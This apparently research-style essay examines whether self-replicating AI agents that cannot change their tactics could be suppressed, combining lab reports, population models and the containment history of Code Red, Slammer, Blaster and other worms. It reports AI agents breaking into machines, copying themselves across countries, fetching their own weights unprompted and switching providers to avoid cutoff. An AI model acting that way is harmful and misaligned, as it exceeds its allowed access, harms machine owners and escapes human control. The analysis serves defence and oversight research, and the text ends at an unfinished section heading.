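# AI agents that can copy themselves but cannot adapt: how dangerous they are and whether they can be suppressed

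## What it means for an AI agent to copy itself without adapting

A self-replicating AI agent is a program, built around a language model, that can install a working copy of itself on another computer, and the copy can then do the same. Such agents exist in laboratories. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) describes a run that began with one agent on a machine in Canada and a single instruction. The agent broke into a machine in the United States, copied itself there and started the copy. That copy broke into a machine in Finland, and the Finnish copy broke into one in India. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes without human help. The model, the program around it and the instruction were the same on every machine.

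Suppose the chain continues past the fourth machine, and one model and its surrounding program spread, unchanged, to many thousands of computers. The owners notice. Security companies analyse a captured copy, close the holes it uses and share a description for recognising the rest, but the copies do not change in response. Would such a population eventually dwindle, as the internet worms of 2001 to 2004 largely did? How much harm could it do first? And if it would dwindle, should the ability to replicate still count by itself as a danger threshold, a level of capability at which a developer or government requires extra safeguards or a halt?

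Much of the disagreement over these questions comes from two words, "fixed" and "suppressed", which people use in several senses.

### The agent and the defences

An AI agent is built around a model, whose weights are a file of numbers. Training fixes these numbers, and they determine how the model responds to text. A model alone only produces more text. To act, it needs a scaffold (sometimes called a "harness"), a program that gives it instructions, tools and memory. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual loop. The scaffold sends the model a goal and a list of available actions. The model replies with an action, and the scaffold carries it out, adds the result to the text, and sends the longer text back for the next step.

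In this arrangement, the agent's experience is recorded in the growing text, and its weights don't change. Engineers call such a model frozen, but its output still depends on its input, so two copies with identical weights and different histories can act differently.

How much an agent must transfer to make a working copy depends on its design. In the chain from Canada to India, each copy carried the full weights, so it needed nothing from outside once the transfer was complete. *Personality Self-Replicators*, a 2026 essay, describes agents that need to copy much less. These agents are built on OpenClaw, a free agent framework, and get their individual character from a few text files of about 50 kilobytes, which take about a second to copy. They rely on a model that a company runs elsewhere. The company can refuse to serve the copies, although the essay points out that such an agent can switch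 to another provider. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) counts only copies that include the full model and can therefore keep running on a local network with no outside connection.

Both kinds are replicators, meaning they make working copies of themselves that can make further copies. Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, count a system as part of the population only if it is active and can help add further members. This excludes a weights file sitting on a disk and a hijacked computer on which nothing is running.

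The precursor of these agents is the computer worm, which *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) defines as malware that spreads on a network by replicating itself from one machine to another. A traditional worm carries a set of break-in methods that its author chose in advance. The two main defences are patches and signatures. A patch is a software change that closes the flaw through which the worm enters, and it protects a machine whether or not anybody has recognised the attacker. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines a signature as "a recognizable, distinguishing pattern associated with an attack", such as a particular string of data inside a virus. If all copies share a pattern, defenders can use one captured copy to write a rule that blocks the others automatically. With an AI agent, the pattern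 might be the weights file, the prompt or a recurring behaviour. For example, the OpenClaw essay suggests that hosting companies look for servers that make frequent calls to model providers.

### Where "autonomous replication and adaptation" comes from

The literature on this subject grew up around a phrase that joins two abilities. The evaluations team of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit which later became the separate organisation METR, introduced "autonomous replication and adaptation", or ARA, in July 2023 in the report by Kinniment and colleagues. By their definition a system is capable of ARA to the extent that it can do all of the following without help:

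- make money, for instance through freelance work or cybercrime;
- turn money or other resources into more computing power;
- install its own weights and scaffold on new systems and improve itself;
- recognise when a strategy fails and adopt another.

They did not require the system to be able to steal its own weights or escape its developer, because they wanted a threshold that would still be informative after someone else had leaked or stolen the weights.

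Replication is only part of this list. An agent could install itself on one machine after another, using stolen computing power, and never improve itself or notice that its approach had stopped working. The 2023 results suggest that an agent can have one ability without the other. Kinniment and colleagues built four agents from GPT-4 and Claude, the leading models of the day, and gave them twelve tasks that they judged easier than ARA. The agents completed only the easiest. They wrote plausible plans and carried out many of the individual steps, but failed to overcome the difficulties they met. In one run, an agent that had to deceive a consenting student with a fake email researched a different person of the same name and based the email on that research. Those models are long out of date, and newer agents have done the copying they could not, in laboratory tests, but the distinction between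 replicating and adapting still applies.

Later papers differ on whether replication includes adaptation. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) uses "persistence" for moving and replicating across infrastructures, and treats "adaptive capability" as a separate property, the ability to change behaviour, strategies or tools to maintain performance when the environment changes. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines self-replication as an agent transferring or deploying its system across computers, and places active evasion of detection at a further, more worrying level. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) includes adaptation in "autonomous replication" itself, and argues that once an AI can replicate reliably, measures such as shutting down servers become ineffective.

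That last argument may hold for agents that can both copy themselves and adapt. It does not apply to agents that can only copy themselves, because it assumes that the copies would find a way around shutdown. The claim that replicating AI would be impossible to stop therefore depends on whether "replicating" includes the ability to adapt.

### Three meanings of "fixed"

When people call a replicating agent fixed, they may mean that its copies have identical files, that its copies behave identically, or that its tactics do not recover after a setback.

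Identical files are the easiest to verify, by comparing the weights, scaffold and instructions on two machines. But copies of the same agent can have different files. The worm that Guan and colleagues built in an isolated test network places the model only on machines with a suitable graphics processor, and copies on weaker devices send their questions to those machines. An OpenClaw agent can also add to its own defining files as it works, so two copies that start out the same may soon differ.

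Identical behaviour means that each copy does the same thing to every target. Traditional worms came close to this because their methods were part of the code. With a language model, identical files can behave differently on different targets. In the chain from Canada to India, the instruction contained no attack code and no information about later targets, and each of the three machines had a different weakness. The same files produced three different break-ins. Guan and colleagues call this "generated logic", in contrast to the encoded logic of older worms. The agent examines a machine, works out an approach for it, and revises the approach if it fails.

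A population of copies has unrecovering tactics if its success rate falls when defenders introduce a countermeasure and then stays down. Adaptation is a change of tactics that restores the success rate. Whether the population adapts in this sense determines whether suppression works. A non-adapting replicator makes identical copies, and its tactics stay the same after defenders respond.

An AI agent that copies its files exactly can still adapt. Exact copying prevents recovery through Darwinian evolution, which requires inheritance, variation and unequal reproduction (Cadotte, 2026, *Evolutionary AI Control*). But a frozen model that reads and reasons can recover in another way. The worm of Guan and colleagues exploited three vulnerabilities that became public only after its model's training ended. It did so by reading the published security advisories while it ran, with no change to its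 weights. If patches closed the flaws that a population of such agents relied on, the agents could learn about new flaws in the same way. Their files could remain identical, since all the copies could read the same advisory.

Air and colleagues write that their agent "adapts", by which they mean that it picks a method to suit the machine it is attacking. Each target machine had a single, easy flaw and no layers of defence, and no defender changed anything in response to the attack. Fitting a method to a target that doesn't change is a real skill, and probably a large part of what recovery would take, but it is not the same as recovering while people are trying to stop the agent.

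Whether a replicator adapts is also a matter of degree. Suppose copies break into machines through ten kinds of weakness, and defenders fix the four that account for most of the break-ins. A copy that meets a patched machine will try the other six. The population has adapted if those six bring the rate of new infections back to its earlier level, but not if the rate stays at a tenth of that level, regardless of how new or inventive the copies' behaviour appears. The same agent might recover from a patch but not from hosting companies learning to recognise its weights file. Finding out whether a replicator is non-adapting therefore requires applying a countermeasure and observing whether the population recovers, because inspecting its files or testing it against passive machines can't establish this.

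### Suppression, elimination and the remnant

Suppression means reducing the number of active copies to a low level and keeping it there, while elimination means removing every active copy. If defenders suppress an outbreak without eliminating it, a remnant of copies survives on machines that no defender reaches, such as a forgotten server or a device whose owner never installs updates.

"Eventually suppressible" can mean that an agent's numbers and harm can be brought down and kept low, or that the agent can be eliminated. An outbreak that peaks at 200,000 active copies, falls to 300 within a few months and stays there for years meets only the first definition. Air and colleagues observe that defenders cannot contain such an agent at a single point and must disable every copy, which is the standard for elimination. Defenders can suppress an agent without finding every copy, as long as the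 loss rate (the share of active copies shut down or lost in a given period) stays above the rate at which the survivors add new ones. As Crawley and Tanaka put it, a population grows only while additions outpace losses, and copies drop out for many reasons: they exhaust their computing budget, lose access, or get detected and shut down.

Cadotte considers agents that escape from an authorised system. If each escaped copy leaves fewer than one successor on average, every family of copies eventually dies out, but the total number of copies can still grow without limit if an expanding authorised population keeps producing new escapees. Suppression then depends on stopping new escapes as well as removing existing copies. The same reasoning applies to a person who keeps re-releasing a worm.

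To judge how dangerous a remnant is, Cadotte advises asking which lineages remain after a safeguard has acted. He points to infections in which a drug clears the susceptible microbes and leaves the resistant ones to cause the next illness. Identical copies that do not adapt survive only by luck, because they were on machines that nobody reached, and they are no harder to stop than the copies that were removed. They can cause a second wave if defences lapse or many unprotected machines come online, so somebody has to keep the patches and signatures in place. A remnant that can change its tactics has time to look for a way around those defences.

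Elimination concerns only active copies, so an eliminated agent could still return. In some of the runs by Air and colleagues, the agent, without being told to, downloaded the model's weights from Hugging Face, a public website for sharing models, instead of copying them from the machine it was on. Removing every running copy of such an agent would leave that public file in place, and anyone could use it to start a new copy.

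A population of replicators that is certain to decline eventually can still do most of its damage before the decline begins. The response lag is the time between a replicator's release and the wide use of an effective countermeasure. A countermeasure that exists but isn't widely used does not end the lag. Guan and colleagues recall that a patch for the flaw exploited by WannaCry, a worm that encrypted hundreds of thousands of systems within days in 2017, had been available for months before the worm appeared.

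### What each kind of evidence can settle

No single body of evidence covers the whole case. Population models show which quantities determine whether a population grows or declines, but not what values those quantities would take, and Crawley and Tanaka state that their theory is not meant for precise prediction. The record of computer worms covers real networks and real defenders, but the worms could not reason. Biology offers long histories of populations with little variation, but their enemies do not share patches with one another. Experiments with AI agents establish what an agent can do, though success against undefended targets says little about survival among defenders who respond. Assessments of shutdown identify who could cut off computing power, money or access, but include only guesses about how quickly those people would act. Damage estimates give the order of magnitude of the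 harm from past outbreaks, and apply to an AI population only to the extent that the targets and the response lag are similar. The history of institutions can show how organisations reacted to earlier scares, which bears on the separate question of whether a suppressed outbreak would work as a warning shot, a limited and visible incident that could prompt preparation for a worse one. However, those scares involved different technologies and different people in charge.

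## What population models predict for copies that never change

Crawley and Tanaka express the balance between additions and losses as an equation for N, the number of active copies. Time passes in intervals of length τ, the average duration of one attempt to add copies. In each interval every copy makes one attempt, which succeeds with probability q and, if it succeeds, adds κ copies on average. Over the same interval a fraction μ of the existing copies drops out. The population therefore gains κqN copies and loses μN, so that

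τ dN/dt = N(κq − μ).

The population grows exponentially if κq is larger than μ and declines exponentially if it is smaller, so the break-even value is q = μ/κ. If each success adds two copies and a tenth of the population disappears per interval, the population grows when more than one attempt in twenty succeeds. This condition does not depend on N, because additions and losses are both proportional to the number of copies. As long as the copies work independently, there is no size above which an outbreak becomes unstoppable or below which it is safe to ignore.

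Patches lower q because fewer attempts find an open flaw. Signatures raise μ because defenders can use them to recognise running copies and shut them down, and a signature used as a network filter also lowers q. Copies that can't adapt keep the same tactics, so neither quantity moves back while the defences remain in place. The defences may still not be enough to stop growth. If break-even is at q = 0.1, a patch that few owners install might lower q only from 0.5 to 0.3, and the population would keep growing, but more slowly.

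### A worked example

The numbers in this example were chosen for easy arithmetic, not estimated from any real agent. Ten copies each make one attempt a day (τ = 1 day). Half the attempts succeed (q = 0.5), each success adds one copy (κ = 1), and a tenth of the copies disappear each day (μ = 0.1). The population therefore grows at a rate of 0.4 a day and doubles about every 1.7 days. When the response lag ends, q falls to 0.05 and μ rises to 0.3, so the population shrinks at a rate of 0.25 a day.

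| | 10-day response lag | 20-day response lag |
|---|---|---|
| Copies at the peak | about 550 | about 29,800 |
| Days of decline until the expected number is one | about 25 | about 41 |
| Total copy-days | about 3,500 | about 194,000 |

A copy-day is one copy active for one day, and the number of copy-days roughly measures harm if every active copy does damage at the same rate. Doubling the lag adds 16 days to the decline but multiplies the copy-days by 55. With these numbers, about 60% of the copy-days fall after the countermeasures take effect, because the population shrinks more slowly than it grew.

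Neither countermeasure would work as well alone. With signatures only (q still 0.5, μ at 0.3), the population would keep growing at 0.2 a day. With patches only (q at 0.05, μ still 0.1), it would decline, but take nearly seven months to fall from 29,800 copies to one.

The equation gives the expected number of copies, but when there are few, luck also matters. *Modeling and Automated Containment of Worms* (Sellke, Shroff and Bagchi, 2005) therefore describes the spread of a worm as a branching process, in which each copy leaves a random number of successors. Under this model, a single starting copy in the example has about a one-in-five chance of dying out with all its descendants before anyone responds. For ten starting copies, the chance that all of them do so is about one in ten million. After the 41 days of decline, when the expected number of copies is one, there is roughly a 40% chance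 that none are left. Ten days later, that chance is above 90%.

### What a replicator that recovers would need

Now suppose that the copies can adapt. A days after the countermeasures take effect, they find a way around them, and q and μ return to their original values. Defenders then need another response lag before they can counter the new tactics. Over one full cycle the population grows during the lag and shrinks for A days, so it comes out ahead only if

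growth rate × response lag > decline rate × A.

At the example's rates and with A = 15 days, the response lag has to exceed about 9.4 days for the population to grow over a cycle. A 20-day lag would multiply the population about seventyfold per cycle, while a five-day lag would cut it to about a sixth. For a replicator that cannot adapt, A is infinite, so no response lag is long enough to meet this condition.

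Adaptation therefore does not by itself make a replicator unstoppable, because defenders who respond quickly enough can wear down a population that recovers every time. The condition assumes that each recovery is complete and that every lag is equally long. A second response might come sooner, because people are already watching, or later, if the new tactics are harder to notice. Defenders can also make things worse by changing their own methods. Cadotte constructs a population that would go extinct under either of two controls applied continuously but grows when the two alternate.

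### Limited machines and the copies that remain

The supply of machines soon limits exponential growth. At a growth rate of 0.4 per day, ten copies would fill a million machines in 29 days, and even before then, many copying attempts would land on machines that already run a copy. Crawley and Tanaka leave this out by holding κ constant, but they say κ should vary with population size where computing power or credentials become scarce.

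An older model, which Jeffrey Kephart and Steve White of IBM published in 1991 for computer viruses, includes the limit. *Epidemic Thresholds in Real Networks* (Chakrabarti, Wang and colleagues, 2008) restates its equation. Infected machines infect others at one rate, their owners clean them at another, and new infections slow in proportion to the share of machines already infected. If cleaning is faster than infection, the virus dies out. Otherwise the infected share levels off at 1 − (cleaning rate ÷ infection rate). *Computer Viruses* (White, Kephart and Chess, 1995) reports simulations of both cases on 100 machines. When the infection rate was five times the cleaning rate, the virus spread and then leveled off. When it was 10% below the cleaning rate, the virus reached a few machines and disappeared.

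In the worked example, additions are also five times losses before any response (0.5 against 0.1), so an unopposed population would settle at 80% of the usable machines. The same arithmetic explains why a remnant can survive. If no patch or signature ever reaches 1,000 of the machines, q and μ keep their old values there, and about 800 copies can persist indefinitely while the rest of the population vanishes.

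This requires the surviving copies to find the other unprotected machines. If they choose targets at random among 100,000 machines, of which 99,000 are fully protected, only one attempt in a hundred lands on an unprotected machine. The effective q is then 0.005, far below the break-even value of 0.1, and these copies die out as well. The exception is a copy on a machine where μ is close to zero, such as a forgotten server. That copy survives whether or not it spreads.

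In *How Prevalent are Computer Viruses?*, Kephart and White found a real divided population of this kind. They recorded virus incidents in a large group of PCs whose users had anti-virus software, training and a central place to report infections. The average incident involved 3.4 PCs while these measures were being introduced and 1.6 in 1991, when they were established. They concluded that viruses could not sustain themselves inside this group. Several of the same viruses were holding steady or increasing outside the group and kept coming back in.

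Their 1991 equation also does not easily explain why many computer viruses survived for a long time at very low numbers. According to *Epidemics and immunization in scale-free networks*, the simple model can reproduce this only if the infection rate is almost exactly at the threshold, which is unlikely to be true of so many viruses. The problem is probably the assumption that all machines have about the same number of contacts. In real networks a few machines have very many contacts, so they are infected repeatedly and pass the virus on. *Graph Theory and Networks in Biology* reports that in networks where contacts are most unevenly distributed, the threshold is effectively zero, so even a weakly infectious virus can start an epidemic.

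For a network of a given size and shape, Chakrabarti and colleagues derive a low but nonzero threshold for the ratio of infection rate to cleaning rate, below which infections die out exponentially. The threshold is one divided by the largest eigenvalue of the network's connection table, and a few heavily connected machines can make that eigenvalue large. If one machine is linked to 10,000 others that have no further links, the average machine has about two contacts. The 1991 model therefore predicts that the virus dies out if cleaning is more than twice as fast as infection along a single link. But the largest eigenvalue is 100, so cleaning actually has to be more than 100 times as fast.

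These network results matter more for copies that travel along existing connections, for example by using stolen logins, than for a worm that picks internet addresses at random and can reach any machine directly. They assume that a cleaned machine can catch the same virus again, which a patch prevents. *Thresholds for virus spread on networks* (Draief, Ganesh and Massoulié, 2006) studies machines that stay immune once cured, and finds that the same eigenvalue determines whether an outbreak that starts small stays small. Above that threshold an outbreak can still become large, but it uses up its hosts and ends. A replicator that cannot adapt therefore depends for its long-term survival on machines that owners clean without patching, machines that nobody touches, and new machines that come online unpatched.

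### Copies that work together

The models so far assume that copies act alone, but Crawley and Tanaka's main result concerns copies that cooperate. In their second model, the N copies make one joint attempt per interval. The chance of success, p(N), rises with the number of copies, and a success adds κN copies, as if one copy had found a way in that all could use. The population grows when p(N) exceeds μ/κ. There can therefore be a critical population size, below which the population declines and above which it grows, even though no individual copy is any more capable. Ecologists call this a strong Allee effect, after Warder Allee, who reported with a colleague in 1932 that goldfish survived longer in a group than alone.

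To find the critical size, Crawley and Tanaka treat a break-in as a search through a branching tree of possible steps. Each further step multiplies the number of paths, so doubling the work deepens the search by only a fixed amount. They conclude that each doubling of the population multiplies the remaining chance of failure by 2 to the power −β, where β measures the gain from collaboration. The critical size is then

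N_crit = N_ref × [(1 − p_ref)/(1 − p_crit)]^(1/β),

where N_ref is the size of a population that somebody has tested, p_ref is its chance of success, and p_crit = μ/κ is the chance it would need to break even. In their example, 16 copies succeed 10% of the time and need 20%, and β is 0.035. The 16 copies would decline, but a group larger than about 463 would grow.

This helps defenders because a population below the critical size declines by itself, and faster as it shrinks. Stronger defences also raise the critical size. If the loss rate in this example rose by half, so that break-even required a 30% chance of success, the critical size under the formula would be about 21,000. But a large release can succeed where a small one failed. Someone who starts 1,000 copies at once could set off growth that a test with 16 would not reveal, even if the copies never change their tactics.

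The figure of 463 is very sensitive to its inputs. Doubling β to 0.07, for example, lowers it to about 86. The evidence for the shape of p(N) is indirect. Crawley and Tanaka cite experiments in which success at reproducing software rose with the logarithm of the number of agents, up to 1,024, but the published OpenAI results they use for cybersecurity tasks stop at 16 agents. The model assumes that one success helps every copy, which fits a widely used login or a flaw in common software but not a break-in at a single company. It also assumes that copies share their findings without delay and that a larger population is no easier to detect. Copies scattered over hijacked machines would have to communicate to cooperate, and defenders can look for that traffic and block it. If a population of 1,000 were split into isolated groups of ten, each group would have the same prospects as a population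 of ten.

### Patching that spreads with the alarm

In the worked example the countermeasures arrive on a single day. Real owners patch at different times, and more of them do so as news of an outbreak spreads. Zou, Gong and Towsley (2002), in *Code Red Worm Propagation Modeling and Analysis*, include this in a model of Code Red, a worm that infected about 360,000 web servers in July 2001. They criticise earlier models for removing only infected machines from circulation, when patches and filters also protect machines that the worm has not yet reached. In their "two-factor" model the number of infectious machines, I, changes according to

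dI/dt = I(βS − γ),

where S is the number of machines still vulnerable, β the infection rate and γ the rate at which infectious machines are cleaned or disconnected. This has the same form as the equation of Crawley and Tanaka, with βS in place of κq and γ in place of μ. (This β is unrelated to the collaboration gain.) But here βS falls by itself as the worm spreads. Infection uses up vulnerable machines. Owners patch others at a speed proportional to the number of machines ever infected, so a bigger outbreak provokes faster patching. The infection rate β also drops, because the worm's own traffic overloads internet routers, and this is the second factor of the name.

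Zou and colleagues ran the two-factor model with a million vulnerable machines, one of them infected at the start. The number of infectious machines rose, peaked and fell, closely matching the observed curve, including a decline in the last hours of 19 July that the older models could not explain. The model estimated that Code Red had infected about 60% of the vulnerable servers online by 19:00 UTC that day, whereas an earlier analysis had concluded that it had infected almost all of them.

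The close fit is limited evidence for the model because Zou and colleagues chose the parameters afterwards to match the data. They say that predicting a future worm would require a way to determine the parameters in advance. The worm's code stopped it from spreading at midnight, so the data cover only a few hours of decline and none of the long tail. The model also treats every removal as permanent, although restarting an infected server cleared the worm and left the server open to reinfection. Yom-Tov, Levy and Rubin note in *Modeling infection methods of computer malware in the presence of vaccinations* that most work comparing malware with biological infections had also relied on theoretical analysis and simulation.

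Only part of the model would carry over to AI agents. The congestion came from infected servers that each ran about a hundred scans at once, and an agent that studies one target at a time would probably not cause it. Patching driven by alarm could well carry over. In that case, a population that does little visible damage would prompt little patching, and the response lag would be longer.

### How fast and how widely defenders must block

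Moore, Shannon and colleagues (2003), in *Internet Quarantine*, asked how good a blocking system would have to be to contain a worm before anyone could patch. They simulated 360,000 vulnerable machines and a worm that, like Code Red, sent ten probes a second to random addresses. They compared blacklisting, in which defenders identify each infected machine and ignore its traffic, with content filtering, in which they block all traffic that matches the worm's signature. They counted the worm as contained if, in 95 of 100 runs, it had infected no more than 1% of the vulnerable machines after 24 hours.

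If every machine on the internet took part, blacklisting worked when defenders reacted within 20 minutes, and content filtering worked when they reacted within two hours. The 20-minute limit comes from how often the worm finds a new target. There are about 4.3 billion addresses, so an infected machine sending ten probes a second hits one of the 360,000 vulnerable machines about once every 20 minutes. If defenders isolate each infected machine sooner than that, it infects fewer than one other on average. If they take longer, the worm eventually infects every vulnerable machine, because blacklisting has to deal with each new infection separately. Content filtering allows more time because a single signature stops all further infections at once, whatever the size of the outbreak.

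Defenders have two hours to respond, rather than 20 minutes, when all copies share a recognisable pattern. Moore and colleagues assume such a pattern, and note that filtering would work no better than blacklisting if a worm's content changed so often that every infected machine needed its own signature. An AI agent could avoid having a recognisable pattern, without adapting in any deeper sense, if its identical files produced network traffic that varied from target to target.

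Defenders have much less time to react to faster worms. When a worm sent 100 probes a second, limiting infections to 10% meant starting blacklisting within 3 minutes or filtering within 18 minutes. At 1,000 probes a second, even filtering had to start within about two minutes.

Those figures assume that every network filters out the worm. Moore and colleagues therefore also simulated filtering at selected places on a map of the internet's roughly 11,600 separately run networks. With a two-hour reaction time, the worm infected over 25% of vulnerable machines even when the customers of three quarters of these networks had filters. Filters at the 40 best-connected internet providers kept it below 5%, because traffic between other networks passes through them. But even with filters at the 100 largest providers, which covered 99.7% of the paths between networks, and a reaction time of under a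 second, a worm sending 100 probes a second infected at least 18% of vulnerable machines through the remaining paths.

Unlike the two-factor model, these simulations include no cleaning or patching, so they can show whether defenders halt growth but not whether the population then declines. Their results also vary more from run to run. After four hours without any defence, the worm had infected 55% of vulnerable machines on average, and at most 80% in 95 of 100 runs. The 100 simulation runs by Zou and colleagues never differed by more than 0.23% of the population, probably because each worm copy started with a fixed delay between attempts, which removed the random variation in how soon the worm found its first few victims.

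The reaction times apply to a worm that infects each machine as soon as it finds it. A replicator that takes longer to make each copy gives defenders longer to respond. In the worked example, a copy produces a successor every two days on average, so isolating each copy within two days would be enough to stop growth, even without a shared signature. How much time defenders would have depends on how quickly AI agents can copy themselves, which only experiments can measure. The unfiltered paths are a problem at any speed, because even a slow population that finds one can keep using it until somebody cleans the machines at both ends.

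## How the internet worms of 2001 to 2004 were contained

Six worms spread widely across the internet between July 2001 and May 2004: Code Red, Nimda, Slammer, Blaster, Witty and Sasser. People sometimes released new versions, but no copy could change its own tactics when defenders responded. These outbreaks are therefore the closest real cases to AI agents that copy themselves but cannot adapt. Researchers measured several of the outbreaks as they happened.

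Researchers tracked the worms mainly with network telescopes, which are large blocks of internet addresses that no real machine uses. Almost everything that arrives there is a probe from a worm or scanner, or a stray reply to an attack elsewhere. A telescope covering 1/256 of all addresses receives about one in 256 of the probes that a worm sends at random. *Code-Red* (Moore, Shannon and Brown) tracked Code Red this way. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) measured Slammer from address blocks scattered around the internet, and *The Spread of the Witty Worm* (Shannon and Moore, 2004) measured Witty.

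| Worm | Start | Machines infected and speed | Patch released | What ended the growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code Red (second version) | 19 July 2001 | 359,000 in under 14 hours; doubled every 37 minutes | 23 days earlier | A stop date in its own code |
| Nimda | 18 September 2001 | Over 450,000 in 29 hours | Before the outbreak | No sharp end; roughly level by November |
| Slammer | 25 January 2003 | At least 75,000, most within 10 minutes | 6 months earlier | Congestion, then a lack of new targets |
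| Blaster | 11 August 2003 | Over 100,000 in a week; at first doubled every 9 minutes | 26 days earlier | Patching, filtering and disconnection |
| Witty | 19 March 2004 | About 12,000 in 45 minutes | 1 day earlier | A lack of new targets, then the destruction of its hosts |
| Sasser | 30 April 2004 | Estimates vary; almost 1.5 million downloads of a removal tool in two days | 17 days earlier | Patching, firewalls and removal tools |

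All six worms exploited publicly known flaws that already had patches. The response lag was the time owners took to install the patch and network operators took to block the traffic. Witty left them almost no time, because it appeared the day after the vendor announced the flaw and the fix. Its victims were running firewall products, so they had taken trouble over security. Shannon and Moore concluded that relying on users to install patches had failed as a defence.

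The infection counts are less accurate than they look. Many internet providers give a computer a new address each time it connects, so one machine can be counted several times. Between 2 and 16 August 2001, Moore and colleagues saw two million addresses sending Code Red, but never more than 143,000 of them in any ten minutes. Routers that put many machines behind one address make the count too low. Telescope counts for Blaster peaked at about 106,000 addresses in a day, but Microsoft reported that its removal tool cleaned 8 million computers in January 2004, so the size of that outbreak is uncertain by well over a factor of ten.

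### The two versions of Code Red

The first version of Code Red appeared on 12 July 2001 and did little damage because of a programming error. Every copy started its random number generator from the same values, so every copy produced the same list of addresses to probe. A newly infected machine spent its time on addresses that earlier copies had already tried. In the network telescope used by Moore and colleagues, all the infected machines probed the same 23 addresses. *Addressing the Threat of Internet Worms* (Paxson, 2005) reports that the worm grew linearly, whereas a working worm would have grown exponentially.

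A week later somebody released a version that started the generator from a different value on each machine. Moore and colleagues found no other difference between the two versions. Each copy searched its own list, and the worm infected 359,000 machines before the day was over.

A person had to make that correction, because copies of the first version would have gone on probing the same list indefinitely, however poor the results. The correction repaired a mistake and did nothing to get round Microsoft's patch of 26 June, so it was not adaptation. The patch stopped both versions because both used the same flaw. But one small edit was enough to make the first week's slow growth a very poor guide to the danger.

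Other worm writers used the same flaw too. CodeRedII, which appeared on 4 August, had unrelated code. It concentrated on nearby addresses, where similar machines were more likely to be found, and left a back door on each infected machine that gave outsiders full control of it. It could not infect a patched server either. New versions of Sasser appeared even faster. Bekker (2004), in *Four Versions of Sasser Worm Spreading Chaos*, counted four by 4 May, the fifth day of the outbreak.

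### How the defences worked on unchanging code

A patch permanently protects a machine from a worm that has only one way in, provided the owner installs it. To find out how many owners did, each day from 24 July to 28 August 2001 Moore and colleagues probed 10,000 addresses chosen at random from those that Code Red had infected on 19 July. In the last week of July the number of patched machines rose by an average of only 1.5% a day, although the news media were covering the worm heavily and predicting its return on 1 August. When it did return, the patched share rose from 32% to 64%. Zou and colleagues assume this kind of alarm-driven patching in their two-factor model. By 14 August owners had patched 66% of the infected machines in the United Kingdom and 13% of those in China.

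Restarting a machine cleared Code Red, which existed only in working memory, but on 19 July many machines became infected while their owners were installing the patch. For Nimda, CERT/CC (2001), a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University that published security advisories, recommended keeping machines off the network until they were patched.

Network operators could protect machines whose owners did nothing. Internet traffic carries a port number, which identifies the program that should handle it, and a router can discard everything addressed to a given port. Slammer was easy to block this way because the entire worm fitted into one 376-byte message, always sent to port 1434, which few essential services used. John Kristoff worked on a university network at the time. He recalls in *Slammer* (2023), published by the Asia-Pacific internet address registry APNIC, that operators identified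 the traffic almost at once and advised each other to block the port. Many sites did so within an hour.

By the time networks were filtering out Slammer's traffic, the worm had already infected nearly every vulnerable machine it could reach. Moore and colleagues found that the filters reduced the flood of traffic but did not limit the number of infections. In the containment simulations, content filtering could contain Code Red if it began within two hours, so an hour would have been soon enough. But a machine infected with Slammer sent about 4,000 probes a second on average, several hundred times as many as one infected with Code Red.

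Code Red spread through port 80, which carries normal web traffic, so blocking the port also cut off legitimate websites. Some internet providers still blocked it in both directions for a time and notified customers whose machines were spreading the worm, which amounted to a quarantine. Nimda could be interrupted with less disruption. It attacked web servers through port 80, but the server then had to fetch the worm's file through port 69, and CERT/CC advised sites to block that port as well.

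Content filters, unlike port blocks, depend on a pattern that every copy of a worm shares. In October 2010, more than seven years after the Slammer outbreak, Liston (2010), in *SQL Slammer Clean-up*, could still separate the worm from other traffic on its port with a single rule that matched two fixed pieces of its code. Witty was harder to filter because each copy varied the size of its packets and the port it sent them to. Its code did this from the start, not in response to defenders. However, every infected machine sent the packets from port 4000, so defenders could look for that.

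In response to Slammer, Kristoff limited how much connectionless traffic, the kind Slammer used, the computers behind each router connection at DePaul University could together send out of the network. If the connection could carry 100 megabits a second, the limit was 10. Normal programs almost never sent that much, but an infected machine could, so the limit slowed the worm and made it easy to identify. The limit did not rely on matching a pattern, so it would also work on a worm whose code differed from copy to copy, though not on one that sent little traffic.

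How hard it was to clean a machine depended on what the worm had done to it. Restarting the machine removed Code Red or Slammer. Nimda altered so many files that, according to CERT/CC, the only safe way to recover was to erase the disk and reinstall everything. Microsoft released an automatic removal tool for Sasser on the third day of the outbreak, and customers downloaded it almost 1.5 million times in the next two days, according to IT World Canada's *MS: Almost 1.5M download Sasser cleanup tool*. Its tool for Blaster came nearly five months after that worm's outbreak. Millions of people downloaded it, but the number of machines scanning for victims hardly changed that month, probably because their owners did not know or care that the machines were infected.

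### The firewall in Windows XP Service Pack 2

A defence that needs no decision from the owner avoids this problem. Windows XP included a basic firewall, but Microsoft left it off by default until Service Pack 2, a major update released in 2004. The firewall discards incoming connections that nothing on the PC has requested, so a probe from Blaster or Sasser never reaches the flawed component, even if the owner has not installed the patch and nobody has yet identified the worm.

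Microsoft's removal statistics from 2005 suggest that Windows XP Service Pack 2 made a large difference. *Two Years Later, Blaster Worm Still Squirming* (Naraine, 2005) reports that 79% of Blaster removals were on the original release of Windows XP and 21% on Service Pack 1, with almost none on Service Pack 2. These figures do not separate the effect of the firewall from that of the update's other security changes, and owners who installed the update may have been more careful than those who did not. Kristoff, who does not work for Microsoft, also remembers a steep fall in the number of Windows machines open to remote attack once Service Pack 2 became standard.

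Firewalls at the edge of a network had worked less well. Paxson concluded that they did not help against Blaster, presumably because people could carry infected laptops into an office, behind the firewall. Nimda got past them by travelling in email and web pages. Witty infected machines through the firewall software itself.

By 2005 Microsoft believed that its response had become much faster. In an interview for *Sasser* by Naraine (2005), a director at its security response centre said that recovery had taken 38 days for Blaster and five for Sasser. She did not define recovery, and the two outbreaks differed in more than the company's response. Still, releasing a removal tool after two days for Sasser, instead of five months for Blaster, was a clear improvement. She also said that 200 million customers were by then receiving patches automatically, which shortens the delay in installing them,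 the part of the response lag that had mattered most in all these outbreaks.

### Welchia, the worm that removed Blaster

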